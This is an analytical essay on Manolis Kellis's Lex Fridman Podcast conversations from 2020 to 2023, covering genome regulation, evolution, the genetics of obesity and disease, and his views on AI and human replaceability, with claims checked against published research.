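# Manolis Kellis on the Lex Fridman Podcast, 2020 to 2023

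## The first conversation, July 2020: the genome as a digital code

Manolis Kellis is a computational biologist and professor of computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he directs the MIT Computational Biology Group. He trained in computing. *Manolis Kellis*, his biography on the website of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), mentions early work on image recognition, robotics and artificial intelligence, and a doctoral thesis that won MIT's prize for the best in computer science. The 2003 thesis compared the genomes of related species to find the stretches that matter. He became known for this kind of comparative genomics, first in yeast and later in flies and mammals.

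Lex Fridman, also a computer scientist, has hosted the *Lex Fridman Podcast* since 2018. It consists of long interviews, many of them with scientists and people who build AI. Kellis has been a guest five times, four of them within four months of 2020. His group keeps a list of his talks, MIT Computational Biology Group's *Longer Research Overview Talks*, with these dates and titles:

| Episode | Date | Title |
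|---|---|---|
| 113 | 31 July 2020 | Human Genome and Evolutionary Dynamics |
| 123 | 12 September 2020 | Origin of Life, Humans, Ideas, Suffering, and Happiness |
| 133 | 25 October 2020 | Biology of Disease |
| 142 | 30 November 2020 | Meaning of Life, the Universe, and Everything |
| 373 | 21 April 2023 | Evolution of Human Civilization and Superintelligent AI |

The transcript of the first conversation comes from *Lexicap*, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made by running the recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. It contains some errors, such as "cook food" where Kellis must have said "kung fu" when alluding to what Keanu Reeves wakes up knowing in *The Matrix*.

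### Two kinds of inheritance

In episode 113 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman began by asking what Kellis found most beautiful about the human genome. Kellis, answering for genomes in general, said that life is digital and that humans did not invent the first digital computer. "We are the descendants of the first digital computer," he said.

Kellis called the genome digital because DNA carries heredity in discrete units. Each position in the molecule holds one of four chemical letters, and copying produces one of the same four letters, never something in between. A trait that depended on the concentration of some substance would weaken each time a parent passed it on, and after a few generations it would "just dissolve away". Kellis overstated the point a little when he said that replication loses no information, since copying errors do occur. But an error is also one of the four letters,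 so later copies preserve it as faithfully as they did the original, and useful errors can accumulate.

Kellis credited the idea of digital inheritance to Gregor Mendel, the nineteenth-century monk whose experiments with peas showed that traits pass down as separate units. Darwin's theory of natural selection needed something like this, because if parental traits blended, a useful new trait would average out before it could spread. Kellis said Mendel's work was neglected for about fifty years, but botanists rediscovered the 1866 paper in 1900. He attributed the neglect partly to the fact that human height, skin colour and hair colour vary smoothly, which seemed incompatible with discrete units.

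The statistician Ronald Fisher resolved the difficulty in the early twentieth century by showing that a handful of discrete factors add up to something close to a continuum. Kellis explained this with height. If five genes each make a person either two inches taller or two inches shorter, there are 32 combinations but only six possible heights, four inches apart. If all combinations are equally likely, the heights already form a coarse bell curve, because 20 of the 32 combinations give one of the two middle heights. In reality, Kellis said, thousands of variants contribute, and each changes height by less than a millimetre, which is less than a person shrinks between morning and evening. The steps are then too small to see, although the variants in the DNA are still discrete.

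Kellis distinguished vertical inheritance, the passing of genes from parent to child, from horizontal inheritance, the passing of ideas and customs between people. He argued that someone from ancient Egypt who grew up today would turn out perfectly normal, as would someone from today who grew up in ancient Egypt, so the differences between the two societies are not genetic.

A long childhood makes this second channel possible. Kellis described it with the biological term neoteny, meaning that humans keep juvenile features, above all a malleable brain, for many years. He and his children had watched a chick in a nest outside their window go from egg to flight in about two weeks. A seven-week-old human is less capable than any other primate of the same age, he said, but at eighteen years "all bets are off". He overstated the contrast with birds when he said they have "no culture", since many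 songbirds learn their songs from older birds and sing in regional dialects.

Kellis was mostly pleased that the internet speeds up horizontal inheritance. He gave an example from the pandemic then under way, saying that Moderna had finalised its vaccine design within a week of the first coronavirus genome being published. He thought the drawback was a loss of respect for expertise, the attitude that "my ignorance is as important as your expertise". He wanted schools to respond by teaching children how to check sources and form an opinion, as well as teaching them facts.

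### Selection, viruses and pandemics

Kellis describes evolution as having two components, "random, blind, and stupid mutation" and "super smart, ruthless selection". He studies selection by looking at which mutations survive. He first lines up matching stretches of DNA from several species, such as human, mouse, rat and dog, and notes which letters differ. In a gene that codes for a protein, each group of three letters specifies one amino acid, a building block of the protein. Changing the third letter often leaves the amino acid the same, so these genes vary mostly at every third position. Genes that work as folded RNA and the short stretches where regulatory proteins bind each vary in their own pattern. Kellis calls these patterns evolutionary signatures. His group had just used them to compare 44 strains from the coronavirus's family. They found that one supposed gene, ORF10, does not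 evolve like a protein-coding gene, and that another gene contains a smaller, previously unknown one.

Fridman asked whether viruses, which find their way from bats to people, are intelligent. "Oh, of course not," Kellis said. Variants arise in thousands of infections at once, and through selection the ones that spread faster become common. A version that kills its host straight away disappears, because a dead host can't pass it on. This explanation doesn't require the virus to want anything. Kellis told listeners to "clean yourself of any kind of anthropomorphism", though he then caught himself saying that viruses want to spread.

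Kellis's position was looser than that reply suggests. He also said, "Intelligent is as intelligent does," and that if a process finds solutions people would call intelligent, whether to call the process intelligent depends on the observer. Fridman argued that viruses vastly outnumber humans, so they collectively do more searching and should count as more intelligent if only results matter. Kellis did not address this argument directly. He replied that humans would not exist without viruses, because viral sequences that spread through early mammalian genomes now serve as switches for mammalian genes.

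Kellis and Fridman then had the episode's one sustained exchange about catastrophe. Kellis said he was "not concerned about the human race". He argued that a germ that kills some people will fail against others because people differ in blood type, in the HLA genes that help the immune system to recognise infected cells, and in the immune receptors that each body assembles by shuffling gene segments. Past epidemics have changed the human genome without ending the species. He mentioned the Black Death, which he said killed 30% of Europe, and malaria, which made the sickle-cell mutation common in Africa because carriers survived it better. His argument is about the survival of the species and is compatible with an enormous number of deaths, as he acknowledged when he said that selection "only comes with a lot of killing".

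Fridman then asked about engineered pandemics, and whether Kellis feared that people would alter a virus and produce something they could not control. Kellis answered that humans are "much dumber" than evolution, then discussed the origin of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. He argued that anyone who set out to build a deadly virus would start from the original SARS virus or a near relative, whereas the closest relative of SARS-CoV-2 belonged to a branch that had never infected humans. Some press reports had interpreted the mixed ancestry of its spike protein as a sign of laboratory engineering. Kellis replied that such mixtures occur throughout the virus family, because two viruses in the same cell can exchange segments.

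That argues against deliberate design in one case but leaves open the question about future viruses. Only the remark about human stupidity bears on them, and Kellis's own account of selection weakens it. Selection eliminates viruses that kill too fast, but a designer who wanted deaths would not face that constraint. The argument from immune diversity doesn't answer the question either, because all its examples are natural epidemics. Fridman did not pursue the question and asked instead how people could strengthen their immune systems.

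### Tags instead of addresses

About an hour after first asking how a genome and a computer store information differently, Fridman returned to the question. Kellis qualified his opening claim, saying in episode 113 that the code at the core is digital but much of what surrounds it, including the brain, is analogue. He then discussed how a cell finds the piece of code it needs.

Kellis described the genome as using content-based indexing, rather than the memory addresses an old-fashioned program uses to call functions. A short tag sits in front of every gene that a given task requires, and proteins that recognise the tag switch those genes on. In his example, a cell that has to process coffee turns on all the genes with a coffee tag. The tags, which biologists call regulatory motifs, are only about eight letters long and work in combination. Some are in promoters, at the start of a gene, and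 others are in enhancers, which lie further away and touch the promoter when the DNA loops round. Promoters, enhancers and the proteins that bind them make up the cell's regulatory circuitry.

Such a system tolerates a lot of disorder. If a thousand letters were inserted near the start of a chromosome, every address beyond that point would be wrong, but nearly every tag would still be beside its gene. A gene can also gain another role by gaining another tag.

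Kellis gave an extreme example from his early work on yeast. Around 100 million years ago, an ancestor of baker's yeast went from eight chromosomes to sixteen, probably because a dividing cell failed to split its doubled genome. To an engineer, he said, duplicating every function in a system would be "totally bogus", but the yeast survived. Losing one copy of a gene does no harm while a spare exists, so selection did not preserve most of the duplicates, and mutations quickly disabled about 90% of them. The remaining pairs were involved in processing sugar, the speed of replication and translation, and adapting to the environment. Kellis linked the duplication to the rise of fruit-bearing plants, whose sugar could support a cell with a bloated and untidy genome, though his only evidence for the link was that the dates coincide.

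He generalised from the yeast that genes pick up tasks over time until one gene serves two purposes, and that duplication then lets each copy specialise. He said that new functions come from the same accidents that break old ones, and that if engineers had designed evolution, "we would still be perfectly replicating bacteria".

### How much of a genome can change

Kellis illustrated how robust genomes are by comparing them to hard drives. He said that flipping 20% of the bits on a hard drive would get its owner in trouble, but that if you flip 20% of the letters in a genome, "you probably won't even notice". Geneticists have published estimates that can be used to check this claim, and these rest on the same reasoning as his evolutionary signatures. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) describes the human genome as the product of a survivorship bias. Letters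 that matter for reproduction have stayed the same over tens of millions of years, while mutation has altered the rest. Geneticists call the letters that selection preserves "constrained".

The number of constrained letters depends on the method. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014) used inserted and deleted letters to estimate that 8.2% of the genome, or 253 million letters, is constrained, with a margin from 7.1% to 9.2%. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* (2023) found 7.1% constrained across mammals but only 3.1% across primates. A lower count is expected among close relatives. *The performance of genetic-constraint metrics varies significantly across the human noncoding genome* (2026) explains that a letter shared by humans and chimpanzees is weak evidence of selection, because the two lineages have had little time to diverge. *Leveraging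 Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (2023) gives the highest of the recent figures, about 13%, which includes letters under only slight constraint; 3.53% met that study's strict threshold.

Comparisons between species can miss letters that matter only in humans. To address this, Kellis and Lucas Ward used variation among living people to estimate that about 9% of the human genome is under selection, nearly half of it outside the regions that other species share. Critics pointed to faults in the data and in how the study handled selection on neighbouring letters, but *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (2025) gives a similar estimate, that mutations are harmful at 9.0% to 9.2% of the letters that do not code for protein.

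Kellis was therefore right about nine times in ten for a single letter picked at random, but wrong about changing a fifth of all letters at once. On the 8.2% estimate, random changes on that scale would hit some 50 million constrained letters. They would alter the first or second letter in 36% of the three-letter units that specify amino acids, and a change there nearly always puts a different amino acid into the protein. Only about one in six of the eight-letter tags that switch genes on would remain intact. No human cell could survive this. A genome might well tolerate the same number of changes if they all fell in the unconstrained remainder, but its robustness would then depend on where the changes fell. Kellis himself gave a counterexample a few minutes later, when he described how a single altered letter in the coronavirus's spike protein had spread from 1% to 90% of cases in almost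 all outbreaks.

### What Kellis said about AI in 2020

Kellis approached AI as a tool for studying biology. "I use computer science to understand biology," he said, and he found methods that did not advance biology less fascinating. Fridman asked about the reverse, understanding biology well enough to create an intelligence that surpasses humans. Kellis agreed that better knowledge of the brain and better AI go together, then turned to why current systems work. He did not discuss what a superior intelligence would mean for people, and he described AI as a next stage of evolution only in 2023.

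He was referring to neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of connections. In episode 113, he argued that they perform well even though they handle only a tiny subset of all mathematical functions, because that subset fits the physical world. Human brains evolved under particular physical laws, and engineers modeled the networks on the brain, so the networks work well on images of that world but badly on random noise. They even make some human mistakes, such as confusing muffins with dogs. Kellis concluded that each further trick scientists learn from the brain could improve AI.

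The weakest step in this argument is the one involving the brain. A network trained on millions of photographs can learn the regularities of the physical world from them, whatever inspired its design. The failure on noise proves little, because noise contains no pattern for any learner to find. Kellis also mentioned evidence against his own argument. An engineer can adjust the pixels in a picture of a zebra so that a network mistakes it for bamboo. People still see a zebra in the altered picture, so the network must be relying on something different from what people use.

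His second comparison was between evolution and deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Both can get stuck at a local optimum, a state that no small change improves even though a better one exists further away. Evolution escapes through changes that at first make things worse, as the yeast's duplication did. Kellis thought that much of deep learning's success came from similar escapes, and gave as examples LSTMs, which are networks that can carry information across a long sequence, and connections that skip layers. Specialists usually explain these devices differently, as ways to keep the training signal from fading over many steps or layers. The comparison also leaves out that training calculates which way to adjust each connection to reduce the error, whereas mutation has no direction.

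Kellis thought messiness was useful in conversation too. When he repeats a student's idea in his own words, he gets it slightly wrong, and by the third round they have an idea neither had at the start. So he doubted that sending thoughts directly from one brain to another would improve on language.

This brought Fridman to Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, which develops implants that connect brains to computers. Kellis had no doubt that such connections would come, but he expected people to learn to control machines by thought long before there was progress in the other direction. He recalled the Palm Pilot, a pocket computer of the 1990s whose makers found it easier to teach users a simplified alphabet than to make the device read handwriting. Implant users, he thought, would likewise learn to produce whatever brain activity the machine responds to, as long as it responds consistently. Babies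 learn in a similar way which signals move which limb, and Kellis thought a child born with a third limb would master it at about the same rate as the other two.

Kellis was more doubtful about writing knowledge into a brain. Memories and thoughts depend on combinations of neurons firing together, and "we know nothing of all that stuff", he said. Fridman suggested that we might not need to understand it, because a brain given enough connections would work out the meaning for itself. Neuralink had already gone from dozens of connections to several thousand. Kellis replied that this was still too few by about seven orders of magnitude, and that his doubt was about input, not the brain's ability to adapt. The distinction makes sense because someone moving a cursor sees at once whether an attempt has worked, while a machine delivering a fact would have to know which pattern of firing stands for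 that fact in a brain whose wiring, as Kellis noted, is unique. Cochlear implants show that the brain can learn to use an artificial input when the input is sound, but Kellis expected people to keep learning facts such as the distance from the earth to the sun through language.

All this takes up a small part of the conversation. In the outline published with the episode, "Deep learning" runs for a little over 6 minutes and "Neuralink" for 9. The recording lasts 2 hours, 29 minutes and 51 seconds on the Lex Fridman Podcast feed, with about 146 minutes after the introduction, so the two sections make up roughly a tenth of the conversation. That estimate leaves out related remarks under other headings. Kellis explains why neural networks suit the physical world under "Biological and computing", and in a two-minute section headed "Simulation" he dismisses the idea that people live inside a computer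 program as "complete BS". If he is wrong, he adds, the machines are welcome to wake him up "and just terminate me now".

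## The other three conversations of 2020: origins, disease and the meaning of life

### Episode 123: how life and thought arose

Six weeks after the first conversation, Kellis returned for episode 123 of the Lex Fridman Podcast and moved from how genomes work to how they began. He said early life needed a way to take in energy, a boundary from its surroundings, and some kind of replication. Molecules could replicate as a group without any one of them copying itself. If A helps make B, B helps make C, and C helps make A, the whole loop grows, and selection can start to favour versions that grow faster.

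Kellis accepts the RNA world hypothesis, which holds that RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, came first and did the jobs that DNA and proteins do now. A strand of RNA stores a sequence, as DNA does, but it also folds up wherever one part of the strand matches another, and some of the resulting shapes can drive chemical reactions. Proteins came next. They have twenty building blocks to RNA's four, so they form more varied shapes, and they took over most of RNA's jobs. DNA came last, as a more stable way to store sequences. Some of the best evidence for this order is that the ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell, still has RNA at its core.

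Fridman asked Kellis to bet on whether life began at the ocean's surface or at hot vents on the sea floor. He did not choose, but he said of the step from chemistry to life, "I think it's inevitable." A single inhabited planet, however, shows only that life can arise. Kellis guessed that Europa, a moon of Jupiter with an ocean under its ice, already has life, because it has an inner source of energy, a protective shell and even oxygen. The oxygen helps his case less than he thought, since Europa's atmosphere is close to a vacuum.

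To detect life there, Kellis would look for chemistry that ordinary reactions could not explain. He said life "supersedes physics", meaning that living things spend energy to maintain differences that would otherwise even out. He also said the brain supersedes life, because people can decide not to eat or not to have children, whatever selection favoured in their ancestors. He placed a series of transitions between life and the brain, including cells with a nucleus, bodies in which only one line of cells passes to the next generation, and nervous systems, which react in milliseconds, whereas switching on a gene takes minutes. The most recent transitions he described were cultural, and he credited the ancient Greeks with the idea that nature follows rules people can work out.

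Kellis thought there was a case that dolphins are more intelligent than humans, judging by their brains and the way they play and learn, but he doubted that anyone could tell. If dolphins had worked out the meaning of life and spent their days splashing about, they would look much like sharks to us. Yet he had "no doubt" that people would learn the language of a human-like alien species within a few weeks. Nobody has managed that with dolphins, so his prediction depends heavily on how human-like the aliens are.

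Kellis thought modern humans had killed off the Neanderthals, whose intelligence was comparable to their own, because "something that almost resembles you is something that you try to eliminate first", although the two groups also interbred. Many researchers give more weight to climate and the Neanderthals' small numbers. He was cheerful about the future. He expected people to spread beyond the solar system and lengthen their lives to suit the journey, and said he would like to live forever.

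The last part of the conversation is about happiness, which Kellis considered the wrong goal. At 42 he had tenure, a house and a family, and felt he had run out of hurdles to jump. He concluded that "life is not about maximizing happiness" but about accomplishing something meaningful, which takes failure and struggle as well as joy. He cited a Greek poem by Constantine Cavafy that wishes Ulysses a long road home to Ithaca, though he credited it to Odysseas Elytis.

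Kellis mentioned AI only once in episode 123, as a comparison for how he had judged his own work. He said that people keep redefining intelligence as whatever machines can't yet do, and that he had likewise dismissed each problem as easy once he had solved it.

### Episode 133: from a genetic variant to a treatment

Episode 133 is the most technical of the five episodes. Kellis began with what genetics adds to the older study of disease, which mostly looked for correlations. If many people with liver disease drink heavily, drinking may have damaged their livers, or illness may have led them to drink. A link between a disease and an inherited variant does not have this ambiguity, because a disease cannot change the DNA a person was born with.

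Geneticists therefore compare thousands of people who have a disease with thousands who don't, and note which variants are more common in those who have it. This identifies a region of the genome, but usually not a gene. Kellis said that 93% of the variants linked to disease lie outside the 1.5% of the genome that codes for protein. Most of them presumably alter how genes are regulated, and a DNA switch can control a gene a million letters away.

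His main example was obesity. In 2007 geneticists found the strongest known link between common variants and obesity inside a gene called FTO. The FTO protein removes chemical marks from RNA, and Kellis said researchers tried for almost ten years to connect those marks with body fat. But the variants lie in an intron, a stretch the cell cuts out before making the protein. Kellis and a team led by Melina Claussnitzer traced the variants' effect to two other genes. A conference host later introduced Kellis as the man who wrote "the most depressing paper of 2015", because drug companies had been comfortable with FTO.

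Kellis divided the work into six steps after the initial discovery:

| Step | What researchers look for | Answer for obesity, as given in the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A region linked to the disease | A block of 89 common variants in the first intron of FTO |
| 1 | The type of cell | Stem cells that give rise to fat |
| 2 | The variant responsible | rs1421085, a T changed to a C |
| 3 | The tag it damages | A short motif rich in A and T |
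| 4 | The protein that binds the tag | ARID5B, which keeps an enhancer switched off |
| 5 | The target genes | IRX3 and IRX5, about 600,000 and 1.2 million letters away |
| 6 | What those genes do | They favour storing energy over burning it |

To find the type of cell, the researchers count how many of the variants linked to a disease, across the whole genome, fall in the enhancers active in each tissue. If one tissue's enhancers contain far more of these variants than expected by chance, the disease probably acts in that tissue. Variants for type 2 diabetes were concentrated in enhancers of the pancreatic islets, which make insulin. Alzheimer's disease was a surprise because seven brain samples, consisting mainly of neurons and two kinds of supporting cell, showed no excess. The researchers found the excess in microglia, the brain's resident immune cells. Obesity variants were concentrated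 in enhancers of mesenchymal stem cells, which can become fat, muscle or bone.

The second step is hard because people inherit DNA in blocks. The 89 variants usually travel together, so all of them are associated with obesity, and data from that region alone can't show which one is the cause. Kellis therefore used evidence from other regions as a Bayesian prior. Each variant starts with the same chance of being the cause, 1 in 89. Suppose the other obesity regions suggest that a variant in a fat-precursor enhancer is twenty times as likely to matter as one elsewhere. If only one of the 89 lies in such an enhancer, its chance rises to 20 in 108, or about 19%. (The factor of twenty is an illustration and does not come from Kellis.) This is far from proof, so the team also looked for a variant that damaged a tag that evolution had preserved in other species.

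The change from T to C damages such a tag. ARID5B binds DNA rich in A and T, and the C prevents it from attaching. It normally silences an enhancer here that is about 12,000 letters long, so without it the enhancer stays on.

Kellis described four ways to find out which genes an enhancer controls. Researchers can glue the folded DNA in place, cut it up, join the loose ends that lie close together and read the joined pieces to see which distant stretches were touching. They can compare people who have different DNA letters at the same position and see which genes differ in activity. They can check which genes are active whenever the enhancer is, across 833 tissue and cell samples. The most direct test of cause and effect is to destroy the enhancer or turn it up or down with CRISPR, a tool that finds a chosen DNA sequence, and see which genes respond.

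In people with more active IRX3 and IRX5, genes for handling fat were also more active, while genes for making mitochondria were less active. Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that release energy from food. Beige fat cells use them to turn surplus calories into heat, while white fat cells store the surplus. Kellis compared body fat to a bathtub that fills through diet and drains through exercise, with heat as a second drain. In carriers of the variant, more of the precursor cells become white fat, and their type is set within the first three days of their development.

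At one point Kellis said that IRX3 and IRX5 burn calories as heat in most people, which contradicts the rest of his account. Most people burn more calories as heat because ARID5B represses the two genes. The 2015 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* confirms this and gives the effect sizes, which Kellis did not mention in the episode. The variant doubled the activity of IRX3 and IRX5 early in the development of fat cells and cut the cells' heat production to a fifth. When the team changed the C back to a T in a patient's cells, heat production rose sevenfold. Mice with Irx3 inhibited in their fat tissue lost weight without eating less or moving more.

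Kellis called the edit a switch between an obese and a lean "phenotype", or set of traits, but that switch happened in cells. Adults with two copies of the risk version weigh on average only about 3 kilograms more than adults with none. Kellis has two copies and said he was "unable to thermogenize". By his figure, 42% of European chromosomes carry the risk version, so about 18% of Europeans would have two copies and another 49% would have one. Most of these people are not obese, so the variant can only be one of many influences.

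### What a treatment would have to do

Knowing the circuit gives drug designers several places to intervene. They could target ARID5B, IRX3 or IRX5, the heat-producing process itself, the choice between white and beige fat, or the single letter in the DNA. Kellis said his team had manipulated every level, but it did so in cells and mice, and he did not describe a treatment for patients.

He also argued that the best drug targets may be genes whose known variants have only weak effects. Selection removes damaging variants of an important gene, so the ones that remain barely alter it. If evolution has tolerated a 2% change, he said, a drug might produce a 70% change and have a much larger effect on the disease. But the same reasoning suggests that larger changes may be harmful, which could be why selection removed them. Some may be harmful only in an embryo, in which case an adult could tolerate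 the drug, but others would be harmful at any age.

Near the end of episode 133, Kellis raised a related problem, which he called an "on-target side effect". A drug may act on exactly the intended gene and still do harm, because the gene has other functions. IRX3 and IRX5, for instance, also help form the heart. He proposed adjusting several genes in a network slightly, and only in the relevant cells, although this requires knowing much more of the circuitry.

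He was nevertheless sure that cures for some of the diseases they had discussed were "only a matter of time". He said the path from discovery to therapy had shortened from about fifty years to about ten. His own example was slower. Eight years passed between the discovery of the FTO link and the paper that explained it, and only then could work begin on a drug based on that explanation.

### A unified theory of disease

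Fridman asked whether medicine could have something like the theory of everything that physicists seek. Kellis replied that unification was "not just foreseeable, it's inevitable". Researchers on schizophrenia, Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancer all need to know which switches control which genes in which cells, and he thought it crazy for each department to work this out separately. He compared the unified approach to dynamic programming, a computing method that solves a shared sub-problem once and reuses the answer.

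His first kind of evidence was that the many variants behind a single disease converge. Several variants may disturb the same enhancer, several enhancers may control the same gene, and several genes may take part in the same process. For example, genes linked to schizophrenia are scattered over the genome, but a number of them are involved in calcium signalling. His second was his group's finding that variants for 540 disorders and traits were concentrated in the enhancers of particular tissues.

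The other was that unrelated diseases share processes. The complement system, a set of immune proteins, plays a part in age-related macular degeneration, a form of blindness for which Kellis has an 8% risk, compared with an average of 6%. It also helps immune cells in the brain remove unused connections between neurons, and this pruning seems to go wrong in schizophrenia. Both findings were unexpected, as was the immune involvement in Alzheimer's.

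This makes a good case for a shared map and for immunologists and neurologists to work together, but it is weaker support for a single theory of how disease arises. The tissue results separate diabetes from high blood pressure quite sharply, and Kellis said microglia play "vastly different roles" in Alzheimer's and schizophrenia. A common wiring diagram would help explain both diseases, but the explanations could still have little in common.

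### The part computation plays

"The traditional biology is dead," Kellis said, meaning the attempt to solve disease by studying one gene at a time. He still wanted specialists to examine individual genes once a genome-wide search had shown which ones mattered. He thought computation belonged in the design of an experiment as well as the analysis, because nobody would collect such noisy data without already knowing how to untangle it.

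One of his examples was a way to label a million cells without handling them one by one. Researchers distribute the cells at random among 100 bottles and add a different DNA barcode to each bottle. They then mix the cells and repeat this twice. Each cell ends up with three barcodes, and there are 100 × 100 × 100, or one million, possible combinations. Kellis presented this as enough to label a million cells uniquely, but because the sorting is random, only about 37% of the cells would have a combination to themselves. A fourth round would give 100 million combinations and raise the share to about 99%.

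Other methods run thousands of tests in one tube. Kellis said a laboratory could test 10,000 DNA fragments at once, for about $10,000, to see how strongly each switches on a gene. This scale matters because there are 120,000 disease-linked variants to check. His group had profiled 10 million human brain cells in a year.

Kellis said little about AI in the episode, and no heading in the published outline names it. He wanted more computer scientists who understand machine learning, and he mentioned neural networks that design drug molecules as one of several technologies coming together. In his introduction, Fridman suggested that artificial general intelligence might require a complete rethink of how engineers build computers, but he did not raise this with Kellis.

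### Episode 142: searching as the meaning of life

Episode 142 begins with about forty minutes on songs. The episode's theme comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a giant computer gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything. Kellis had collected facts about the number for his 42nd birthday, such as the giant panda's 42 chromosomes, and cheerfully agreed that people start with the number and then find reasons for it.

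His own answer was that "the whole search itself is the meaning". He said that asking about meaning is part of human nature and makes life worth living, whereas "when you found it, you're dead". He also thought humans were unusually free to search, because they spend little time feeding and have a large brain left over for art and other things with no direct purpose. In his view, each person conducts their own search, and humanity as a whole conducts another.

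The difficulty is that a search needs an object. Someone who fully accepted Kellis's answer would already have found the meaning of life and, on his own account, should stop looking. His remarks about legacy suggest a less circular version. He said he doesn't plan for a legacy, but he took evident pleasure in the students he had trained, the lectures he had put online and the researchers who had built on his papers. These are worthwhile whether or not anyone settles what the meaning of life is, and they fit the view he gave in September that a good life accomplishes something meaningful.

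Kellis also thought humans stand apart because they can understand the world at many levels at once, from particles to the history of the cosmos. A lion hunting a gazelle experiences smells and movement but knows nothing of the mitochondria in its muscles or the sunlight stored in the grass. He still considered life inevitable on other planets, but was less sure about minds like ours, since dinosaurs dominated the earth for 135 million years without developing one.

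Kellis also values differences between people because they can complement each other. He chooses students who share a mission but have different skills, and said that he and his wife need each other because they think so differently. In his account, ideas also move people around. People who love physics may go to CERN and those who love genomics to Boston, where they meet, produce new ideas and sometimes have children. Genes and ideas therefore evolve together, although ideas, which are inherited horizontally, spread much faster than genes.

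Kellis said that the asteroid Apophis had a very high chance of wiping out humanity in 2068, but that he was "not worried at all" because 48 years is an eternity in space technology. The odds of an impact were in fact tiny, and in 2021 NASA ruled one out for at least a century.

Episode 142 contains far more about AI than the two before it. Kellis said humans share their reasoning layer with machines, which can also play chess and solve equations, and he imagined a system that becomes aware of its own hardware and designs something better. He argued that engineers set up an AI's architecture but its behaviour emerges from learning, much as a human mind emerges from about 20,000 genes and an upbringing. He therefore rejected the view that AI isn't really intelligent because people programmed it.

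He repeated his doubts about sending knowledge directly between brains, and said that two people's memories of the same film scene are linked to different childhoods. He argued that one could not simply copy even GPT-3's parameters into a larger successor to OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that the easiest way to pass on its knowledge would be through continued conversation. Engineers do something similar when they train one model on text generated by another.

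Kellis said that GPT-3 had the same architecture as GPT-2 but more of it, just as the human brain resembles a much-expanded ape brain. For GPT-4 and GPT-5, he asked, "do you just need a ton more hardware?" GPT-4, released in 2023, kept the same basic architecture, though progress since then has come from better training methods as well as hardware. Fridman suggested that a GPT-10 might reach superintelligence through scale alone. The two men then discussed whether consciousness might arise in the same way, but not what a superintelligent system might do to people.

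## The 2023 conversation: AI as the next stage of evolution

Between the fourth conversation and the fifth, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, and AI became the main subject. The outline of episode 373 of the Lex Fridman Podcast has seven headings that name AI or a halt to its development:

| Heading | Minutes and seconds |
|---|---|
| Humans vs AI | 9:06 |
| AI alignment | 6:24 |
| Impact of AI on the job market | 11:39 |
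| Human-AI relationships | 10:04 |
| Being replaced by AI | 12:26 |
| AI rights and regulations | 5:43 |
| Halting AI development | 13:11 |

These add up to about 69 minutes. The recording is 2 hours, 35 minutes and 52 seconds long, according to a listing for the podcast, with about 149 minutes remaining after the introduction. AI therefore takes up at least 46% of the conversation, compared with roughly a tenth in July 2020. The count excludes what Kellis said about AI under other headings, such as "Biology research".

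### Evolutionary baggage

Fridman began by asking what makes humans irreplaceable, and Kellis answered that it is their baggage. Everyone inherits a different set of genetic variants and has to learn human civilisation from scratch, so no two people end up with the same mind. Humans also carry evolutionary baggage, the older layers of instinct and emotion beneath their reasoning. Kellis compared AI to a brain with only a neocortex, the part most involved in reasoning and language, and no limbic system, the structures involved in emotion and memory.

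Kellis thinks these layers feed creativity, and that people lose something when they try to be purely cerebral. In episode 142 he had said that humans share their reasoning layer with machines. By 2023 machines were quickly getting better at reasoning, which gave him a reason to look for what makes humans distinctive in the layers below it.

All vertebrates have the same basic brain regions, as Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen point out in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020). Evolution enlarged and rewired those regions in mammals rather than stacking new ones on top, so the popular picture of a rational brain sitting on top of an emotional one is inaccurate. Kellis's point about the value of emotion still holds. In a 1994 experiment, Antoine Bechara and colleagues asked people to draw cards from four decks, two of which paid well at first but lost money overall. Healthy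 players learned to avoid the losing decks, but patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobe that links emotion to decisions kept choosing them, although their intelligence was normal.

The claim that AI has no such baggage is harder to assess. A language model has no hormones and no childhood, but it learns from text written by people who had both. Dasgupta and colleagues found in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022) that models, like people, judge the logic of an argument better when its conclusion is believable. So a system can pick up human habits from text, whether or not it has anything like the feelings that often accompany them in people. Baggage is therefore a better explanation of where human creativity comes from than of what machines will be unable to produce.

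### Work, relationships and being replaced

If Kellis is right about baggage, people are most likely to keep the work where it matters who did it. For example, a reader may want a memoir from someone who lived through the events, no matter how well a machine could write one.

The wider hope is that machines will produce so much that people can give up jobs for vocations, work they would choose even without the pay. John Maynard Keynes had a similar hope in 1930, predicting that his generation's grandchildren would work about fifteen hours a week. Output per person in rich countries has grown roughly as much as he expected, yet a full-time job still takes up most of the week. Greater output evidently frees people's time only if they receive enough of the income and are content to take part of the gain as leisure.

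Baggage also matters in relationships, because if a machine has no limbic system, its affectionate words have no human kind of emotion behind them. This matters far more in love, which most people think requires feeling on both sides, than when someone wants advice or a patient partner for practising Italian. But people become attached to machines without settling whether the feeling is mutual. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested, some grieving for what they called a friend, that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

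Kellis welcomed the idea of becoming replaceable because it would leave him free to grow in other directions. He also liked the thought of a digital twin that could give his knowledge and advice to more people than he could ever meet. This fits what he said in episode 123 about running out of hurdles at 42. It seems to contradict his opening claim that humans are irreplaceable, unless a machine can take over a person's role without becoming that person. His 2020 point that memories are tied to a person's own childhood suggests that a twin would not become him, because one trained on his lectures and papers would have his conclusions without most of those ties.

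His attitude is easier to adopt with tenure. A professor whose twin answers students' questions gains time for research, while a translator or an illustrator in the same position may lose an income. Whether a replacement frees someone to grow depends on who owns it and who receives the money it earns.

### AI in biology and medicine

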